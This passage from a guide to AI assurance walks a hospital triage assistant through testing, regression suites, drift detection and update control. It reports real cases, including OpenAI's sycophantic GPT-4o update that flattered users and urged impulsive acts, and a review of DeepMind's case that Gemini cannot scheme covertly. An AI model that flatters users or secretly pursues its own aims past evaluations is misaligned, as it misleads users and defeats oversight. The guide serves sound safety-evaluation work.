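Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, relies more on judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release, including collision risk, cybersecurity and compliance with traffic rules. Waymo sets the targets beforehand, and a safety board makes the final decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked whole deployments. The paper doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can't check how strict they are. Fixed rules are safer for a hospital approving its first AI assistant, because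 it has nothing comparable to Waymo's years of driving data.

### After a failure

Suppose the first round of edge cases includes a message from a chemotherapy patient who feels well but has a temperature of 38.5°C, and the assistant marks it as routine. The supplier adds a sentence about chemotherapy and fever to the assistant's instructions, and the message now goes to the urgent queue. This result proves very little, because the supplier knew which message the assistant had to get right.

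The nurses therefore write 40 new messages about infections in people with weak immune systems, such as transplant patients and people without a spleen. The assistant misses nine. The supplier then finds that the real cause is the instructions, which define urgency mainly by how ill the patient feels. After the supplier rewrites that definition, the assistant misses none of another 40 new messages. This result only supports an upper limit of about 7.5% on the miss rate for messages of this kind, but it is much better evidence than the repaired case. The nurses add the new messages to the permanent set.

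The hospital should finish such repairs before the shadow trial. A repair changes the system, so if the supplier made one after the trial, the 600 clean results would come from an earlier version than the one the hospital would use.

### Conditions of use

Besides unrestricted use and refusal, the hospital can approve the assistant with conditions. The UK's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* ends formal testing with a recommendation to proceed, proceed with conditions, or do more work. If the assistant fails only on messages that software can recognise, such as those in Polish, the hospital can keep those messages away from it. If the failures are harder to predict but a person would catch them in time, the hospital can add a human check. It should refuse the assistant if neither measure brings the risk within the limit.

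Waymo's safety board also decides how a release may be used. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. Favarò and colleagues count these choices among the company's ways of reducing risk. The hospital's six months at one clinic also reduce risk, by limiting how many patients an unexpected fault could reach.

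Test results can show where to set such limits. In a case study on the UK government's website, Advai describes testing a system with difficult and hostile inputs to find the points beyond which it is likely to fail, then using those points as operating limits. Suppose the hospital's testers hide the same symptoms in longer and longer messages, and the assistant catches all of them in messages of up to 400 words but misses one in ten at 600 words. The hospital could then send every message over 400 words to a nurse.

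Software can count words, so this limit is easy to enforce. A limit such as "not for confused patients" would be useless, because someone would have to read the message to know whether the limit applied.

Advai acknowledges four limitations. The tests can't cover every scenario, and experts have to keep repeating them as technology and threats change. The organisation also needs its own experts to decide which failures it can tolerate, and limits that are too strict can stop a system from adapting to new data. If strict limits sent half of the hospital's messages to a nurse, the assistant would save little time. The case study explains the method but gives no measurements of how well the limits work in use.

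The assistant also needs a fallback. The hospital's is to read messages in order of arrival. A vandal could trigger this fallback by sending ten false emergencies, but patients would be roughly as well off as before the hospital bought the assistant. The UK framework suggests measuring how long it takes to shut a system down and how often staff override it. It also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to take over, so staff should practise working without the assistant.

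### The criticism that authors argue towards the answer they want

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

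The same paper describes Nancy Leveson's more general criticism that an author who presumes a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reject some other objections to using them but accept this one as credible.

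AI developers have strong reasons to reach a favourable conclusion, because they have usually spent a great deal on a model before anyone writes its safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise recent work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when they tested it. A hospital that buys a finished product can't change the design, but it can write down its claim and the main objections before testing.

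The usual response to Leveson's criticism is to have someone else challenge the argument. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the best humans and aware of its situation, and that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of about four person-months in which the reviewers set out to show that the model wasn't safe to deploy.

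The reviewers found that the case never defined "severe harm". They also challenged its central step by citing two accidents in which nobody needed stealth to get past the ordinary controls. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities being tested in real use.

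The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Some of the gaps are therefore less damning than they sound. But the accidents are a good objection to the argument however DeepMind used the document, and an author hoping to show that the model was safe could easily have failed to look for them.

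Anthropic's risk reports have had similar scrutiny. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk of its models autonomously contributing to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the argument, because it thought Claude Opus 4 could be doing some harmful reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal. METR (2026) found in March that the evidence in a later report was generally clear but the analysis was weak in several places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's overall argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review, so outside challenge can at least change what a developer writes.

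Outside challenge can also fail. Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case for not doing its job properly. The reviewer's task therefore matters. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* explains how the company, which makes software for safety-critical systems, asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe and record every doubt. They then try to eliminate the doubts one by one. Confirmation bias helps here, because an engineer who wants to prove the system unsafe will look hard for faults.

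A written record makes it harder to forget an awkward doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard card that records who raised the doubt, which part of the system it affects, how serious it is, what the team did about it and what risk remains. The card also lists the events that should reopen the question. On the hospital's card about overlooked emergencies, one such event would be staff no longer reading every message. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in only two case studies, but the cards take little effort to use.

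A good document can still mislead a reader who doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody involved really understands. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they don't understand. They have designed tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on anyone. The medical director could start by explaining, without notes, why 600 clean results don't cover emergencies that everyone overlooked.

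### The two decisions

The company approves its meeting tool after a few days of testing, with a one-page assurance case. In this invented result, employees checked summaries of 60 past meetings and found that two (3.3%) recorded a decision wrongly, which is within the company's limit of 5%. The true rate could be as high as 10%, but the company accepts this because a wrong summary usually wastes only a few minutes. When people talked over each other, the tool often credited remarks to the wrong person. The company therefore requires participants to check the list of decisions and bars managers from using the summaries in staff reviews.

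The hospital approves version 4.2 of the assistant for six months at one clinic. The assistant may move messages up but never down, and messages of more than 400 words or in other languages go straight to a nurse. Staff see only the urgent flags, because a "routine" label might encourage them to skim. The medical director signs the decision and names the person who can switch the assistant off. The approval lapses after six months unless the hospital renews it.

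One different result would have reversed this decision. Suppose that during the trial a patient wrote "my left arm has felt heavy since lunch, can I move my appointment?" and the assistant marked the message routine. It would then have missed one urgent message in 600, or 0.17%. That rate is only a third of the limit, but the upper bound would be about 0.8%, or 16 missed emergencies a year across the whole hospital. The rule allowed no misses, so the hospital would have had to refuse to use the assistant.

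This may be unfair to the supplier, since a test that allows no misses also fails many good assistants. The hospital accepted that risk when it chose the shortest trial. It shouldn't repeat the trial with the same version, because a poor assistant would get a second chance to pass by luck. The supplier first has to find out why the assistant missed the heavy arm, fix the cause and show that the new version recognises other signs of a stroke in messages it hasn't seen. The hospital can then start a new trial, perhaps with 950 urgent messages and one miss allowed.

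## Testing again after release

The hospital approved version 4.2 of its assistant for six months at one clinic. During that time the supplier will probably want to improve it, and the clinic's patients may start writing about different things. Either change could make the trial results out of date, so the hospital has to decide what will trigger a new test and which tests to repeat.

### What should trigger a new test

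The UK's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* tells teams to retest a model whenever the model, its data or the software that feeds it changes. The hospital needs to retest on other occasions too, because an assistant can become less safe even when its supplier changes nothing.

| Trigger | Example | How the hospital finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A changed part | A new model, instruction, tool or filter | The contract requires notice |
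| A silent update | The company behind the language model alters it without telling anyone | 200 fixed messages run every night |
| Drift | The clinic begins to treat pregnant patients | Weekly counts of each type of message |
| An incident | The assistant doesn't flag a stroke | Staff report it |
| A new use | A second clinic wants the assistant | Someone checks the written intended use |
| The calendar | Three months pass without any of these | A date in the diary |

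Unannounced updates are the hardest to notice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company didn't announce an update to ChatGPT because it expected the effects to be subtle, and then had to withdraw it within days. The hospital's supplier can't warn the hospital about an update it hasn't been told about, so the hospital runs the same 200 messages every night. Suppose two runs of an unchanged version usually differ on about six of them. If 20 differ one night, something has almost certainly changed. The hospital can detect this without labelling the messages, but someone then has to find out whether the change made the assistant worse.

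### What carries over to a new version

The 600 clean results from the shadow trial apply to version 4.2. A programmer who changes one line of ordinary code can often work out which functions the change affects and retest only those. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, because one new sentence in its instructions could alter its answer to any message.

If the supplier offers version 4.3, the hospital can reuse its stored messages, the nurses' labels and its operational profile, as long as patients still write in much the same way. It can also rely on its earlier test of the off switch if nobody has changed the switch. Version 4.3 needs its own pass, which the hospital can seek by running it on the same 600 urgent messages. This takes minutes instead of 16 weeks. If 4.3 misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is again 0.5%, provided that nobody used those messages to build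 or choose it.

That condition gets harder to meet with each update. Suppose the supplier submits ten versions, all just over the limit and with unrelated mistakes. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The hospital should cap the number of attempts, tell the supplier as little as possible about which messages failed, and add fresh messages regularly.

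The old version's record in use may also be evidence for the new version. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that apply such evidence to a changed system if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. They also cite a method for staged deployment, in which safe operation on a small scale supports the next, larger step. Their example log records the software version with every decision. The hospital should do the same, because otherwise nobody can tell later which version the record belongs to.

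It is hard to justify assuming that an update to an AI system is an improvement. Developers nearly always believe it is, and sometimes they are badly wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the safety argument for a change into two claims: that the agreed change is adequate, and that people implement and deploy it correctly. Either claim can turn out to be false even after the tests have gone well.

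### Updates that passed their tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Results from the company's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the positive results from users.

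A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so the score could rise as the fault got worse. OpenAI believes that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

After two days of monitoring the release, including users' feedback, OpenAI could see the problem clearly. It adjusted the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat doubts about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

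A service can also get worse while its model stays the same. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company shared work between servers raised the error rate, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour. Two more faults appeared in late August, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

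Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault was also too rare at first for an ordinary test to detect. Of 1,000 test questions, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if this made Claude answer all eight incorrectly, its score would have fallen by less than one point, which is well within normal variation. User complaints eventually led the company to investigate, though they were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic then developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

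One of the three faults appeared after engineers removed an old workaround. They had added it in December 2024 because a bug sometimes discarded the model's most likely next word. In August 2025 they took it out, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that it had been hiding. Testers therefore have reason to keep the test cases that led to a workaround even after engineers think the workaround is unnecessary.

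In spring 2026, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic's tests did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model, mainly in its coding tool, Claude Code:

- On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default. Its tests had shown slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but users preferred the better results. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
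- On 26 March a bug began to delete the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several sorts of test and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April a new instruction told the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

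Only the last two were failures of testing, since the first was a poor choice between quality and speed. Anyone who tested the models through Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong, because the changes didn't affect it. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use exactly the same version as customers.

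Waymo's driverless cars had a more dangerous fault. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains why some of its cars stopped and then drove on. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could register as blocking the bus and move out of its way. The report doesn't name the tests that the release had passed, but they evidently didn't expose this interaction between the new prediction method and the old feature.

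Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of a vehicle driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such cases. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason. Waymo installed a repair in stages between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. At that point it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

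The violations continued after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In a letter that NHTSA published, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's message. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the repair, but School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the count at 24 by mid-January 2026.

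One of the January cases had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US transport accident investigator NTSB, the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Waymo could have tested its software for months without finding the worker's mistake.

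*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the period includes the summer holidays and police don't see every violation.

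On 30 November Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one was for driving into closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second fault may have a different cause from the earlier school-bus fault, but in both the car stops and then moves off too soon. After the school-bus fault, a tester could have tried every other situation in which a car must stay stopped.

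### The tests to repeat

After every change, the hospital reruns a regression suite. It contains the 150 edge cases that the supplier has seen, the easy cases that every system passes and every message that caused a past failure. These cases don't change, so a new failure comes from either the assistant or chance, and running each case several times helps to tell which. The 150 secret cases are a better test of whether the new version is good.

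People also need to read live messages. The clinic receives about 10,000 a year, of which 100 are urgent. Staff still read every message, so they can record any emergency that the assistant didn't flag. As in the shadow trial, a second nurse reads a random tenth of the unflagged messages, which takes about eight hours a year.

Over six months, the clinic should get about 50 urgent messages. An assistant exactly at the limit of one miss in 200 would have a 22% chance of missing at least one and less than a 3% chance of missing two or more. The hospital therefore investigates the first miss and switches the assistant off after the second. Six months without a miss would add little to the 600 clean results. Those months mainly let the hospital see how staff respond to the flags.

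Drift measures compare what patients write now with what they wrote during the trial. A common one, the population stability index, adds up the changes across all types of message:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Analysts often treat an index value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. Suppose messages from pregnant patients rise from 2% of the total to 12%, and all other messages form a second group. The index is 0.19, which is a good reason to investigate. If messages from chemotherapy patients rise from 0.1% to 1%, the index is only 0.02, even though a dangerous type of message has become ten times as common. The hospital should therefore count the dangerous types separately.

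The right answer can also change while the messages stay the same. If doctors learn that a new medicine can cause internal bleeding, a patient's complaint of tiredness may become urgent. Counting message types would not reveal this change, so a doctor has to review the labels from time to time.

A staged release helps only if someone measures the right outcome for long enough. The clinic gets about 27 messages a day but only two urgent ones a week, so a one-day trial of version 4.3 would reveal a crash but almost certainly not a rise in missed emergencies. A better plan is to run 4.3 in shadow for four weeks, so that both versions sort every message but staff see only the flags from 4.2.

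The hospital also needs to be able to return to the old version, so the contract should oblige the supplier to keep it running for at least three months. Until the old version is back in use, staff fall back on reading messages in order of arrival.

Sometimes narrowing a system's use is enough. Waymo found that its cars could drive into floodwater and added weather restrictions while it worked on a repair, according to a 2026 NHTSA recall letter. Another NHTSA letter describes similar limits on freeway driving after Waymo found that its cars could enter closed construction zones. If an update made the assistant worse at handling long messages, the hospital could lower its 400-word limit and send more messages to a nurse.

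### How many cases it takes to notice a change

Suppose the old version makes some error on 1% of messages and the new one makes it on 2%. Testers who try each version on a separate random sample need about this many cases per version:

cases = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The number 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has got worse, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real rise (the power) at 80%. The result is 6.18 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,800 cases per version. The clinic would take more than nine weeks to receive that many messages.

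Missed emergencies are much harder to track this way. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.5% to 1% takes about 3,700 urgent messages per version, and the whole hospital receives only 2,000 a year. But the hospital mainly needs to know whether the new version is within the limit, and its 600 stored messages are enough for that. A version that misses 1% of urgent messages has less than a 1% chance of catching all 600.

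Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm produces an average of 52 × 5% = 2.6 a year, and people who have investigated a few may ignore a real one. If the hospital sets the false-alarm chance at 0.1%, it needs about 4,600 cases per version to keep its 80% chance of catching a real rise in a given week. When a test raises an alarm, the hospital could instead repeat it on fresh cases and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. That cuts false alarms to about one every eight years, but lowers the chance of catching a real rise in a given week to 64%.

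Paired comparison usually needs fewer cases. Testers run both versions on the same messages and look only at those where one version fails and the other doesn't. Messages that both versions get right, or both get wrong, can't show which is better. The number of cases is then roughly

cases = 6.18 × share of messages where only one version fails ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| How the new version's errors relate to the old one's | Only one version fails on | Messages needed |
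|---|---|---|
| It repeats all the old errors and adds errors on another 1% of messages | 1% | about 620 |
| It fixes half the old errors and adds errors on another 1.5% | 2% | about 1,240 |
| Its errors are unrelated to the old ones | 3% | about 1,800 |

Exact calculations give somewhat higher figures when the counts are this small. Even in the last row, the nurses label 1,800 messages instead of 3,600, because both versions use the same messages.

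Sequential tests limit the false alarms that come from checking repeatedly. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War. To look for a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, testers start with a score of 1. Each error doubles the score, because an error is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.99. If the error rate is still 1%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs or how often testers check it.

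An alarm set to go off at a score of 20 would take an average of about 850 messages to do so if the error rate had doubled, but only about 55 if it had risen to 10%. Testers therefore find a severe fault quickly and don't have to guess its size in advance. But they have to know the old error rate, and the score falls while the error rate is unchanged, so a fault that begins later takes longer to detect. Many testers never let the score fall below 1, which removes this extra delay but allows an occasional false alarm.

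### Approving updates in advance

If every update needs a new approval, a supplier may leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this problem in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer applying to sell an AI-enabled device can include a plan for future updates. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

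*FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025, after a first version in December 2024. A manufacturer can't use a plan to make every change it wants, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application.

The hospital could put a similar plan in its contract:

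| Part of the plan | What the hospital and the supplier agree |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | New examples of emergencies in the instructions; a newer release of the same language model |
| Tests to pass | No new failure in the regression suite; no miss among the 600 stored urgent messages; four weeks in shadow |
| Likely impact | More false alarms; less attention to old symptoms when the supplier adds new ones |
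| Changes that need a new decision | Moving messages down the queue; new groups of patients; removing a filter |

As with the first trial, both sides set the pass marks in advance. The main weakness is that the supplier has to foresee its changes, and the worst problems come from effects that nobody expected. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked good separately, so the hospital should insist on testing the finished system with all the supplier's changes combined.

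Small losses can also add up. If ten updates each raise the miss rate by 10%, the final rate is about 2.6 times the original, but comparing each version only with the previous one is unlikely to detect the rise. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with both version 4.2 and the version before it.

### How often to test each system

| When | Meeting summariser (class 1) | Message sorter (class 3) |
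|---|---|---|
| Every night | Nothing | The 200 fixed messages |
| Every week | Nothing | Counts of message types, flags and emergencies that the assistant didn't flag |
| Every month | Nothing | A second nurse reads a random tenth of the unflagged messages |
| Every three months | Nothing | The regression suite, and a doctor's review of the labels |
| After a change | The same 60 meetings, if the supplier releases a new version | All the tests in the change plan, plus new attack tests if the model, instructions or filters changed |
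| After an incident | Someone corrects the summary and tells the supplier if the error keeps recurring | An investigation, and new cases of the same kind |
| Before a new use | A new risk class | A new risk class and a new decision |
| On a fixed date | Once a year, a manager checks how people use the summaries | After six months, the approval lapses unless the hospital renews it |

The company can leave most of its column empty because employees who attended a meeting will usually notice a bad summary. It still needs the annual check, in case managers have started using the summaries in staff reviews.

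The hospital's testing schedule is too slow for an urgent repair. If version 4.2 turns out to miss strokes, keeping it in use while the repair runs in shadow for four weeks would leave patients exposed to a known fault. The hospital can switch the assistant off while it tests the repair. A hospital that had cut staff because the assistant sped up the work could not do this safely, and would be under pressure to install the repair before testing it properly.
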